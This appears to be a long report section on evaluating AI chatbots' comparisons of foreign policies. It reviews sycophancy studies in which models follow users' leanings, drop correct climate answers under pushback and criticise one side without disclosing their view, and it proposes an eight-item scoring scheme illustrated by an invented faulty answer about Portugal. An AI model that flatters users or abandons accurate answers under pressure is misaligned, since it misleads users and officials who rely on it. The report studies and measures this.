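A user can also state an opinion. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects models in *Advising or Convincing?*, using 220 contested questions. Fifty were about public policy, including whether to replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income. They first made each of six models choose a side. In new conversations, they then asked the model either to argue for a given side or to help a user who leaned one way think the question through.

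All six models could argue for either side at nearly full strength. When users wanted help with policy questions, however, the models behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's lean.
- Grok 4.6 tended to push the side it had chosen.
- Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies.

Two other models graded the replies, and their grades matched closely, though both could miss the same errors. Each type of request used only one English template, so other wordings could produce different results.

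The side a model had chosen also affected which points it made. Across all subjects, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned toward the opposite side, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. In 85% of these critical replies to users who wanted help thinking a question through, the model didn't say that it had a view. In a country comparison, the model could mention Portugal's failures to one user and its successes to another.

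### How a user's examples could produce handpicked cases

None of these studies counted the countries a model named, so extending their findings from one-sided arguments to handpicked cases is an inference. Suppose ten countries adopted a drug law, and deaths later fell in five and rose in the other five. A user mentions two of the countries where deaths fell and asks for more evidence. The examples make the model more favorable to the law, as arguments did in the experiments above. It then selects cases that fit this view, adding the other three countries where deaths fell. The user now has five successes and no failures, even though every statement about them may be true.

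*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar loop in people's own searches. Someone who looks only for cases that fit their idea collects a biased sample and mistakes it for strong evidence. In the example, the user also seems to have support from a second source, although the user's own examples influenced its answer.

The model might not need to change its view. A user who asks for "other countries where this worked" has requested a list of successes, so the fault lies partly in the question. The harm comes when the user treats the list as a test of the policy.

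A model might instead notice that the user's examples all point the same way and add a failure. The Affordable Care Act result suggests that one contrary case can sometimes change an answer, but someone has to bring it up. Researchers could test this with versions of one question that mention two successes, two failures or no countries, and count which adopters the model adds. If users who mention successes get more successes back, that would directly support the inference.

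### Pushback after a correct answer

Users can also steer an answer after they have received it. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model gave way at least sometimes, and some ended up agreeing with false claims, such as that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

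Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users objected. Of the answers that changed, about 80% did so at the first objection.

The researchers challenged the models on facts about the climate, not the effects of policies. Evidence about policies is usually weaker and more disputed, so models might give way even more easily when a user insists that a foreign reform worked. Every changed answer in this test was a mistake because the researchers challenged only correct answers, but a model would sometimes be right to change its answer about a policy if the user had better information.

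The report included a separate set of 656 policy questions. Models did relatively well on the effects of single policies but badly when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) gives the average as 33.8%, against 33.3% for guessing. The reference answers came from a climate simulator, En-ROADS, so they depend on its assumptions. But the weakness matters for countries that introduce several measures together, as Portugal did when it changed its drug law and expanded treatment.

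### Effects on readers

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested whether one-sided AI search results change readers' attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants received results that were for or against the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller but statistically significant effect.

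People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. Biased content had more influence on people who held "machine heuristic" beliefs, roughly that machines are more accurate and objective than people. But it had less influence on people who already trusted AI, a surprising result that needs another study before anyone relies on it.

Foreign policies are often unfamiliar too. Few people could list the countries that have decriminalized drugs, so a reader may know few counterexamples to three well-told successes. The experiment supports that concern but doesn't test it, because the participants read slanted material about a voting system, not a set of foreign cases.

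In an earlier experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants who talked to a biased model shifted both their opinions and their choices in a budget exercise towards the model's bias, whichever party they had supported before.

### Why the wording changes the answer

Length limits could explain some of the missing caution. Okumura generally capped answers at 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and a detailed plan for a meeting could use up most of that, so a warning at the end might never appear. But the academic answers generally had the same cap, and so did the advisory answers about report writing, 34 of which showed causal caution. An answer also needs only a sentence to name one alternative explanation. Pradhan and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens and still found large differences between models, although they measured which side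 the answers took and not causal caution. Length therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause, and repeating the advisory prompts with a higher limit would be an easy way to check.

The models may also have understood the requests reasonably well. Someone who asks how to explain a decision effectively wants help with the explanation, and many human consultants would provide it without questioning the data. This interpretation fits how often the models were cautious when asked "How should we judge this?"

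It can explain why a model stays silent about a problem, but not why it makes a claim the data don't support. Gemini's 60 advisory answers averaged 0.47, and only 4 scored 2 or more. At least 36 must therefore have scored 0, meaning they treated the pattern as cause and effect without even a vague reservation. A good consultant could prepare the slides and still warn that somebody in the meeting might ask about the other changes.

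Okumura favors the explanation that developers tune models to be helpful, which makes them less likely to express doubt when a user wants a recommendation. UNESCO similarly linked training that rewards agreement with users to models' readiness to give way. The explanation fits the reminder's success and the similar drop in all four of Okumura's models. It overlaps with the previous explanation, since models learn what users want partly through tuning.

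But tuning for helpfulness doesn't always have the same result. Pradhan and colleagues' six models could all argue for either side, yet on policy questions some followed the user and others gave no verdict. They attribute the difference to choices in each model's training, deliberate or not. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model. Developers could test Okumura's explanation more directly by giving the same prompts to one model at several stages of its training. If causal caution disappeared from its advisory answers mainly when tuning on people's ratings began, the case against helpfulness training would be much stronger.

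## Expert review of long answers and observation of real use

Someone who knows a country may notice omissions that a fixed scoring rule misses. Several organizations have had experts or journalists review chatbots' answers, and others have tried to find out what ministers ask chatbots. The expert reviews mostly cover one country, document or news story at a time, so they test the descriptions that go into a comparison rather than the comparison itself.

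### Chatbots on 15 countries

In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) examined how eight chatbots describe sensitive subjects in 15 countries. The study covered two topics per country, such as healthcare and drug use in Romania, or elections and LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt. One group of experts wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference text on each topic. A second group asked the free versions of the chatbots short, neutral questions during 2025, in English and in local languages, and scored the answers using the reference texts as a guide.

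The experts gave each answer 1 to 5 points for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. A balanced answer treats the relevant sides fairly and doesn't leave any out.

| Quality | Some of the higher country averages | Some of the lower country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | UK 4.69, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 3.75 |
| Factuality | Brazil and Egypt 4.38, Canada and Japan 4.25 | Mexico, Romania and Colombia 3.75 to 3.81 |
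| Balance | Brazil 4.12, Spain 3.94 | Peru 3.38, France and India 3.50 |
| Tone | UK 4.56, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 4.00 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four scores. It was above 4.10 for the UK, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and at or just below 3.88 for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. An answer can score well by being polite. One that gets 5 for neutrality and tone but 3 for factuality and balance averages 4, although factuality and balance matter much more to someone comparing policies.

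Chatbots did best on social policy and welfare, with an overall average of about 4.13, and worst on historical memory and corruption, with about 3.98. This ranking is mildly encouraging for policy comparisons, though the gap is small.

The experts' notes are more useful than the scores. Chatbots usually described institutions correctly but left out what had gone wrong with them. On Romanian healthcare, they mentioned low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely omitted a series of hospital fires, scandals over infections caught in hospital, and patients having to bring their own supplies. On British immigration, few gave details of the abandoned plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda or of its cost relative to its results. A user who wanted to learn from either country would get little warning about these failures.

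The answers also left out dates. Those on French secularism often explained the principle without mentioning the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools, the 2010 ban on covering the face or the 2021 law against "separatism". Without those dates, readers can't check the trend before each law and may mistake the three laws for a single policy. But the prompts asked for brief descriptions, and a follow-up question might have brought out the missing laws.

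Dragomir and colleagues link the differences between countries to how much material about each is available, especially in English. This explanation fits the UK and Indonesia better than it fits Egypt, which scored well, or France, which was among the lowest on balance. The topics also differed by country. The UK's included the National Health Service, which chatbots described very well, while Indonesia's were the conflict in West Papua and a president accused of clinging to power. Asking about healthcare in all 15 countries would have separated the effect of the country from that of the topic. Each country's average covers only 16 combinations of chatbot and topic, so a one-point change in one score would move the average by 0.06.

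The study also doesn't compare the chatbots with humans. Some evaluators scored the experts' reference texts, but the published results cover only the chatbots. A local specialist limited to one paragraph might have averaged 4.9, or might also have left out the hospital fires and averaged 4.2.

### Claims checked against policy reports

A model can also misdescribe a policy when it has a good source. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND, an American research institute, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*. They assembled claims about the contents of published policy reports and asked AI systems to judge how true each claim was to its source. They had hoped to generate the claims automatically, but the systems struggled to write complex ones, so people had to substantially revise and correct the AI drafts.

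The systems had to place each claim in one of six categories rather than call it true or false. The categories allow for claims that are partly inaccurate, that the report doesn't support, that follow only by inference, or on which the report presents conflicting opinions. These distinctions matter for before-and-after evidence. For example, a report that says drug deaths fell after a reform for unknown reasons supports the claim "deaths fell after the reform" but not "the reform reduced deaths." A model that can't tell these claims apart could cite a careful foreign study as proof that a policy worked, even though the study didn't conclude that.

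Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%. This is well above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six categories, but the systems were still wrong about half the time. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish small mistakes from large ones. Confusing a direct statement with a reasonable inference does little harm, but accepting a claim that the report contradicts could reverse a conclusion. The tests were preliminary and used baseline systems. Abdurahaman and colleagues suggest trying newer reasoning models and other ways of retrieving documents.

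They also recommend adding claims that draw on several documents, to test whether systems can combine findings and identify where sources agree or conflict. Comparisons between countries nearly always require this. A report on Portugal and one on Oregon may define a drug death differently, cover different years and use different counterfactuals. Each can be clear about its own case without mentioning the other.

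Small error rates also add up when an answer covers several countries. An argument about five countries might need one claim about each. A model that correctly judges 90% of claims about single reports will get all five right only about 59% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. It can also make errors when combining the reports.

### The same question on different days

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested whether leading models' answers stay the same over time. Full Fact staff asked the models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance.

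Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Several models also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, Scotland, but not England, set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018. An answer that lists "the UK" as an adopter overstates the policy's scope and hides that England is a neighbouring non-adopter, useful for comparison with Scotland. The same problem affects any comparison involving a country with strong regional governments.

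Full Fact counts a model as consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question. For country comparisons, it would make sense to also check whether the model cites the same places. It could cite Portugal and Switzerland one day and Oregon the next, with every statement in both answers correct. A user who asked only once would not know that the evidence varies.

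Larger reviews of news answers have also found frequent errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of the answers had at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or policy detail. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

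Grok had the highest error rate there but the highest overall score in the 15-country study, at 4.59. The two studies used different questions and tested the chatbots at different times. Their scoring also differed. Forum AI used AI judges calibrated to match its experts and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single error, while Dragomir and colleagues rewarded detail and balance. A long answer full of names and figures can score well for detail but still be counted as wrong because of one error. A ranking from either study is therefore a poor guide to which chatbot would compare countries best.

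Language may explain some of the errors about foreign policies. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants and found that they routinely misrepresented news in every language and territory. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* examined the sources chatbots cited for news from six BBC regional services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. If chatbots search for policies in the same way, an answer about Portugal's drug law may rest on English summaries instead of Portuguese records. An answer based on a summary that wrongly says Portugal legalized drugs would repeat that mistake.

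### What ministers and officials ask

In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion. Euronews reported that his questions included "What have others done?" and "And should we think the complete opposite?" If "others" meant other governments, which he didn't specify, the first question asks for a cross-national comparison. It is fairly neutral because it asks what others did, not where a policy worked, and the second question invites an objection. Nobody has published the answers, so it is impossible to tell which countries they covered or whether they influenced any decision.

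Sweden's government offices have since blocked ChatGPT and Claude for another reason, as Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* reported in October 2026. According to *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból*, on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, officials feared that staff would share confidential information, and Microsoft's Copilot remained available. Officials can therefore still ask Copilot what other countries have done and get a poor comparison.

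The fullest account of government use is *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland. It reports that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day. He gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks it to organize them and add two or three ideas, then reflects and repeats the process, usually four or five times.

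When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements may be true if the ministry treats organizing one's thoughts as private use. AlgorithmWatch argues, reasonably, that a digital minister's thinking about policy is hard to separate from the job. It also cites a study by the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT as evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure ideas and organize information.

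Actual prompts rarely become public. The magazine New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. Among other things, he asked for podcast recommendations, a definition of digital inclusion, and an explanation of why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The last is a causal question about policy, but it doesn't involve other countries. The UK government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

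In summer 2025, the UK government's chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it down as commercial tools replaced it. The usage figures don't show how many messages were about other countries' policies.

It is also hard to trace a decision back to a chatbot from the result. After the Trump administration announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots suggested the same one for fixing trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the chatbots' possible influence "unprovable", and the formula was simple enough for officials to have devised themselves.

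### An argument about France and Switzerland

Since officials' real prompts were mostly unavailable, AlgorithmWatch wrote its own and varied the details. One test happens to include a comparison between countries. The model was asked to rate the strength of an argument that climate policy should include nuclear power because nuclear-heavy France has far lower emissions than "renewable-focused Switzerland". When the prompt attributed the argument to KOF, an economic research institute in Zurich, the model rated it 0.78 out of 1. When the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58.

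The model's stated reason for the lower rating was that the foundation was very unlikely to make such an argument. AlgorithmWatch points out that many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. A surprising attribution can be a sign of misquotation, which is a reason to doubt who made the argument, but the model was asked to rate how strong the argument was.

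A more obvious flaw is that the comparison uses Switzerland as the country without nuclear power, although Swiss reactors have long supplied around a third of the country's electricity. Even if the description were right, two countries would be too few to isolate the effect of nuclear power. The two assessments that AlgorithmWatch quotes discuss the source's reputation but raise neither of these problems.

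In another test, a policy analyst asked the model to answer emails from the offices of two German politicians, one on the center-left and one on the center-right. Both offices had asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. The model's reply to the first office was that the evidence favored strong regulation, and its reply to the second was that it favored caution, each with "medium" confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the two emails also expressed opposite concerns, so the model may have responded to the opinions in the emails rather than the politicians' names, much as some models followed users' views in the experiments by Pradhan and colleagues.

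AlgorithmWatch presents these as examples of what can happen and does not estimate how often it does. Similar changes to other prompts did not have this effect, and the chatbot's replies sometimes included a note that the request assumed a particular answer.

### Whether anyone checks

Government guidance generally tells officials to check what a chatbot produces. The UK's AI Playbook asks them to "review and validate AI outputs", and Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight. AlgorithmWatch found that such documents rarely explain what a reviewer should do, and warned that an answer can be accurate but skewed.

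Checking each fact in a briefing can fail to reveal that its cases were handpicked. Suppose an official receives a briefing with three foreign successes, confirms that the laws, dates and results are correct, and accepts it. The official would find the missing failures only by starting from a list of countries that adopted the policy, which takes longer and requires knowing that such a list matters. The German guidelines also recommend trying several prompts. That could help if the official uses one to ask where the policy failed, but five versions of "where has this worked?" would probably return much the same successes.

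Nobody knows how often officials make either kind of check, because much of the use goes unrecorded and governments have released few prompts. Corrected or withdrawn documents can't be used to estimate the rate, because they come to light only when somebody spots a mistake, and a made-up reference is far easier to spot than an omitted country. Even with a full count of such documents, calculating a rate would require the total number of briefings that officials prepared with a chatbot, including those without errors.

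Officials and advisers also picked convenient foreign examples long before chatbots existed. To estimate a chatbot's effect, a department could randomly assign analysts to write about the same foreign policy with or without one. Experts who didn't know which analysts had used a chatbot could then count the countries that had adopted the policy but were missing from each briefing. The department could also record how many of the cited sources each analyst had opened.

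## Criteria for scoring a model's comparison

Counting the countries missing from a briefing measures only one of its possible faults, so the scheme below covers eight. It is a proposal based on the methods and findings described so far, not an established standard, and nobody has tried it on a large set of answers.

### Eight items

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy description | Wrong on a point that matters | Broadly right, but vague or out of date on a detail | Right for every country used as evidence |
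| Rule for choosing countries | None | A loose one, such as "countries like yours" | Defines what counts as adopting the policy and explains why some adopters get more space |
| Contrary adopters and non-adopters | Neither | Some of them | Results for all adopters, at least in summary, and for a non-adopter |
| Trend before the policy | Missing or wrong | Given for some of the countries used as evidence | Given for all of them, or covered by a cited study that allows for it |
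| Simultaneous changes | None, or only "other factors" | At least one specific change | The main changes, and what they mean for the conclusion |
| Transfer to the asker's country | Assumed, or only "every country is different" | Names a condition that the effect depends on | Checks that condition in the asker's country, or asks the user about it |
| Strength of conclusion | Claims far more or far less than the evidence supports | Somewhat too strong or too weak | Matches the evidence |
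| Sources | None, or they don't support the claims | Support some of the main claims | Support all of the main claims |

The maximum score is 16. "Simultaneous changes" includes changes in how a country records the outcome. If the evidence comes from a randomized trial, the grader leaves out the item on earlier trends.

Equal weights are convenient but arbitrary, and a total can hide a serious error. An answer could score 14 while describing the wrong law. Graders should therefore report all eight scores and disqualify any answer that scores 0 for the policy description, the earlier trend or the strength of the conclusion.

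### What the scheme borrows from medicine

Medical reviewers have used checklists like this for years to judge individual studies. Cochrane, an organization that reviews health research, has a group called EPOC whose *Suggested risk of bias criteria for EPOC reviews* (2017) lists seven criteria for interrupted time series, including whether other events could have affected the outcome and whether the intervention changed how data were collected. Reviewers should exclude a study that compared the periods before and after the intervention without accounting for the earlier trend, unless they can reanalyze the data. The disqualifying score of 0 for ignoring the earlier trend follows this rule.

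An older Cochrane EPOC form is a precedent for three levels of scoring. Reviewers marked each criterion as "done", "not clear" or "not done", and changed "not clear" to "not done" if they couldn't get the missing information, which is stricter than giving one point.

The other model is ROBINS-I, the tool that Cochrane recommends for studies without random assignment. Sterne, Hernán and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* that reviewers first describe a "target trial", the ideal randomized experiment that the study is meant to imitate. The trial doesn't have to be feasible, and one of their examples randomly assigns whole countries to ban smoking in public places. Describing a target trial for Portugal quickly exposes a vague question, because someone has to decide whether countries in the trial would only remove criminal penalties or also pay for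 more treatment.

Reviewers then assess several kinds of bias, most of which have a counterpart in the scheme. Confounding covers earlier trends and simultaneous events. Classification of interventions covers whether researchers correctly recorded who received the policy and when it began. Selection of the reported result covers running several analyses and publishing the most interesting one. An answer that includes only the three favorable countries out of ten has a similar flaw.

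ROBINS-I has no item for whether a study's findings transfer to other places. Sterne and colleagues define bias as an error about the people or places studied, so an unbiased study may still not apply anywhere else. The scheme needs a separate item for this because users ask about their own country. Reviewers also use ROBINS-I to assess one result from one study, while a model's answer may cite several. An answer can cite a weak study and still score well if it makes clear how weak the study is.

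The current version of the tool, which Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, normally sets the overall risk of bias at the level of the worst category. That is a good reason not to rely on a total score. Only three of the eight items are disqualifying, though, because applying the rule to all of them would probably fail nearly every chatbot answer, and the test would then not distinguish poor answers from decent ones.

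### Selection skew

The item on contrary adopters requires judgment, but part of it can be turned into a number. Selection skew is the share of favorable cases among those an answer cites, minus their share among all adopters:

skew = (favorable cases cited ÷ all cases cited) − (favorable adopters ÷ all adopters)

Suppose five of the ten countries that adopted a policy improved, and an answer cites three of the ten, all of which improved. The skew is 3/3 − 5/10 = 0.5. There are 120 ways to draw three countries from ten, and 10 of those draws contain only countries that improved, so a random draw would give this result 8.3% of the time. If the answer cites two countries that improved and one that didn't, the skew is about 0.17, and a random draw would be at least that favorable half the time.

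One answer is therefore weak evidence that a model handpicks its cases. Researchers could ask for three cases on each of 20 policies, where each policy succeeded in five of the ten countries that adopted it. A model that chose at random would cite three successes for one or two of the policies, and would do so for five or more only about 2% of the time. Asking about one policy 20 times would be less informative, because the model might name the same famous countries each time.

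A scorer can't expect the same skew for every policy. If nine of ten adopters improved, an answer that cites three successes and no failures has a skew of only 0.1, and 70% of random draws of three adopters would give the same result. A negative skew means the answer favors failures.

"Favorable" should refer to the policy's estimated effect, not to the raw change. The researchers can leave countries without a credible estimate out of both shares and report how many they left out.

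The measure has two other weaknesses. A model may cite successes because they are famous, so researchers still need to compare adopters of similar size and wealth. The formula also counts every cited country equally, even if the answer has three paragraphs on a success and half a sentence on a failure.

### Building the questions

Each test question needs some comparable non-adopters and a complete list of adopters, with the content and date of each law, the earlier trend and the best estimate of the effect. The list should also include earlier versions of each law, because Feng counted three to five times as many wrong-state answers when checking answers against an incomplete record. Court rulings can also change a law. According to *20 years of Portuguese drug policy*, a 2008 Supreme Court judgment made it a crime again to hold more than ten days' supply of drugs for personal use, so Portugal's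 drug law was slightly different in 2009 than in 2007.

The test set should include some policies for which large studies rule out any sizable effect. Du and colleagues tried something similar with real data on research grants in the Netherlands, asking models whether the figures showed a bias in favor of men. All the models they tested attributed the differences in success rates to gender bias or to Simpson's paradox, but a proper analysis supported neither explanation. If the only studies of a policy are too small to detect a sizable effect, the right answer is that nobody knows whether it had one, and the test set should include separate questions for such cases.

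Researchers should also write three versions of each question: a neutral one, one requesting the case for the policy, and one requesting the case against it. Only the neutral version is suitable for measuring skew, but descriptions of the laws and earlier trends should agree across all three. If a model mentions only in the case against the reform that deaths in Portugal were already falling, it had that information and left it out of the case for the reform. In a fourth version, researchers could request advice to present at a meeting, the kind of request to which models gave less cautious answers in Okumura's experiment.

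Finally, some versions should supply the figures but rename the countries, which helps separate what a model remembers from how it reasons. This extends the idea behind Du and colleagues' relabeled drink.

| | Sound answer with renamed countries | Unsound answer with renamed countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound answer with real names** | No problem found | The model may be repeating published criticism of a famous case |
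| **Unsound answer with real names** | The country's reputation, or a false memory, may be getting in the way | The reasoning itself is probably at fault |

Both versions must contain the same figures, or the comparison would also reflect whether the model could recall them. Changing the names may not be enough to hide a country. A model could recognize Portugal from a drug law that took effect in July 2001 and sent users to three-person panels, so the researchers would have to shift the dates and describe the panels more generally. Renaming also keeps the model from applying background knowledge that a good analyst would use, so the renamed version can't replace the one with real names.

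### The Portugal answer, line by line

The invented answer from the first section scores as follows:

- **"Yes."** This recommends a policy for the user's country without considering anything about that country. Transfer: 0.
- **"Portugal legalized drugs in 2001 …"** Selling drugs remained a crime, so the description is wrong on the main point. Policy description: 0. The word also exaggerates how much changed. Laqueur (2014), in *Uses and Abuses of Drug Decriminalization in Portugal*, found that in the year before the reform, under 1% of people in prison for drug offenses were there for possession. The previous law, from 1993, already described the punishment of users as "quasi-symbolic".
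- **"… and drug deaths fell in the years that followed."** The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy pointed out that deaths had begun to fall before decriminalization and that they rose between 2004 and 2006. The answer mentions neither, nor the expansion of treatment. Trend before the policy: 0. Simultaneous changes: 0.
- **"Two other countries that relaxed their drug laws have done well too."** The answer doesn't name the countries, so nobody can check the claim or calculate the skew. Rule for choosing countries: 0. Contrary adopters and non-adopters: 0. Sources: 0, since the whole answer cites nothing.
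- **"The policy therefore works."** Strength of conclusion: 0.

The total is 0 out of 16, which is unsurprising for an answer written to contain errors. A repaired version is a better test of whether the scheme can distinguish between degrees of quality:

> Possibly, but the foreign evidence doesn't show that it would reduce drug deaths. Italy (1975, with a break from 1990 to 1993), Spain (1983), Portugal (2001), Mexico (2009) and the US state of Oregon (2021) all removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs, including heroin, and other places may have too. I focus on Portugal and Oregon because researchers have studied them closely. Portugal kept drug sales illegal and sent users to a panel instead of a court. According to Laqueur, it had rarely jailed people for drug use before the reform, and drug use did not change dramatically afterwards. Deaths fell, but the US Office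 of National Drug Control Policy noted that the decline had begun before the law. Portugal also expanded treatment around the same time. In Oregon, deaths rose as fentanyl spread, and a study that accounted for fentanyl found no clear effect of the law. Deaths also rose in neighboring Washington State, which made possession a crime again in 2021. Much depends on your country's current situation. Does it jail people for possession now, and does it have treatment places for those who want help?

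| Item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy description | 2 | Accurate for the countries used as evidence |
| Rule for choosing countries | 2 | Defines an adopter and explains the focus on two |
| Contrary adopters and non-adopters | 1 | Includes Oregon and Washington, but no results for Italy, Spain or Mexico |
| Trend before the policy | 1 | Given for Portugal but not for Oregon |
| Simultaneous changes | 2 | Names treatment and fentanyl, and draws a cautious conclusion |
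| Transfer to the asker's country | 2 | Asks about two relevant conditions |
| Strength of conclusion | 2 | Claims no more than the evidence supports |
| Sources | 1 | Doesn't name the Oregon study or give a source for the treatment expansion |
| **Total** | **13** | |

The missing points would be hard to get without more research. *What Can We Learn from the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (Hughes and Stevens, 2010) compares Portugal's trends with those in Spain and Italy, and that comparison would be a useful addition. But by Laqueur's dates, both countries had decriminalized possession by 2001, so an answer that presented them as non-adopters would be wrong. An answer could still use them to show what was happening in similar countries with no new law, if the effects of their own laws had settled by 2001.

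Most studies that cover many countries are about cannabis. *Against the stream* mentions a study of 38 countries in which liberalizing cannabis laws was associated with slightly more use among young people, mainly girls, and only after five years. It also describes a comparison of 20 countries in which more people sought help for drug problems after liberalization. Both studies would improve an answer about cannabis, but an answer that used them as evidence about heroin deaths should lose points for transfer.

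### Grading the argument as well as the conclusion

A model can reach the right conclusion through an argument that doesn't support it. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in about 65,000 reasoning traces, the step-by-step explanations that models write before answering. Six models from Meta and Alibaba answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and government in six languages. The researchers translated the traces into English, removed the final answers and asked another model which option the remaining text supported. If that option differed from the original answer, they counted the trace as inconsistent.

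| Inconsistent traces, range across the six models | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.9–3.1% | 8.5–13.3% |
| Correct answers only | 0.6–2.0% | 6.3–8.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 3.4–12.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Some correct answers therefore followed reasoning that supported a different answer, which a test of answers alone would miss. This matters for policy comparisons because someone who reads a bad argument for a true conclusion about Portugal could apply it to another country and be wrong.

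The percentages are only rough. In a check on 24 traces, the judging model picked the same option as the human graders for 15. In one of the paper's own examples, about population growth, the judge picked an option that the trace had explicitly rejected. Translation may also explain part of the Korean result. Rates for Ukrainian, which doesn't use the Latin alphabet either, were only 2.3% to 4.9%, and the researchers' small check of translation quality covered only Spanish. Policy comparisons are much longer and less clear-cut than these questions, so the rate for them could be quite different.

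Consistency isn't enough. The invented Portugal answer is consistent, since a reader who saw only its middle two sentences would guess that the conclusion was "yes", but its evidence is wrong and incomplete. A grader can adapt Ovalle and colleagues' method to catch this. The grader removes the conclusion, compares the remaining text with the full list of adopters, and writes down what the evidence supports before looking at the model's conclusion. This makes it harder to excuse a weak argument because the conclusion seems right.

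### When experts or graders disagree

Experts disagree about what many policies did, which might seem to make any scoring scheme pointless. Hughes and Stevens (2012), in *A resounding success or a disastrous failure*, examined two reports on Portugal that reached opposite verdicts. The "resounding success" came from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, and the "disastrous failure" from the head of the Association for a Drug Free Portugal. Both relied on real data:

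- On cannabis use among school students, the critical report used a survey that showed a rise of 142% around the time of the reform. The longest-running survey showed 60%. The Cato report used a survey with a later fall of 27% to 30%, while the others showed 16%.
- On deaths, the Cato report compared 1999 with 2006. It left out the sharp rise in 2007, although it used figures from that year for drug use. The critical report focused on that rise and ignored the higher number of deaths before the reform.

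A grader can mark down both reports without deciding whether the reform succeeded, because each left out contrary evidence that was available. The scheme has no separate item for handpicking years or surveys, so the grader would have to penalize that selection under the item for the strength of the conclusion. Sterne and colleagues accept that experts using ROBINS-I may also disagree, but they expect the tool to make the disagreements explicit.

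Calculating selection skew requires judging whether the policy succeeded in each country. Where experts disagree, researchers can calculate it both ways. Suppose five of ten adopters clearly improved, two are disputed, and an answer cites three of the clear successes. The skew is 0.5 if the disputed countries count as failures and 0.3 if they count as successes, so the answer leans towards successes either way.

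Graders may also disagree about the answer itself. When two people read the same traces for Ovalle and colleagues, their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 on which option a trace supported but only 0.39 on whether the reasoning was coherent. *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis* (Yang and Zhu, 2026), a preliminary paper covering just two cases, also describes human evaluators disagreeing with one another.

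Scorers should agree more often on narrow questions such as "Does the answer name a non-adopter?" than on broad ones such as "Is the argument coherent?" The second version of ROBINS-I takes this approach, using rules to turn answers to small questions into a suggested judgment, and Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* presents the changes as a way to make assessments more reliable. Each item in the scheme could have two or three such questions.

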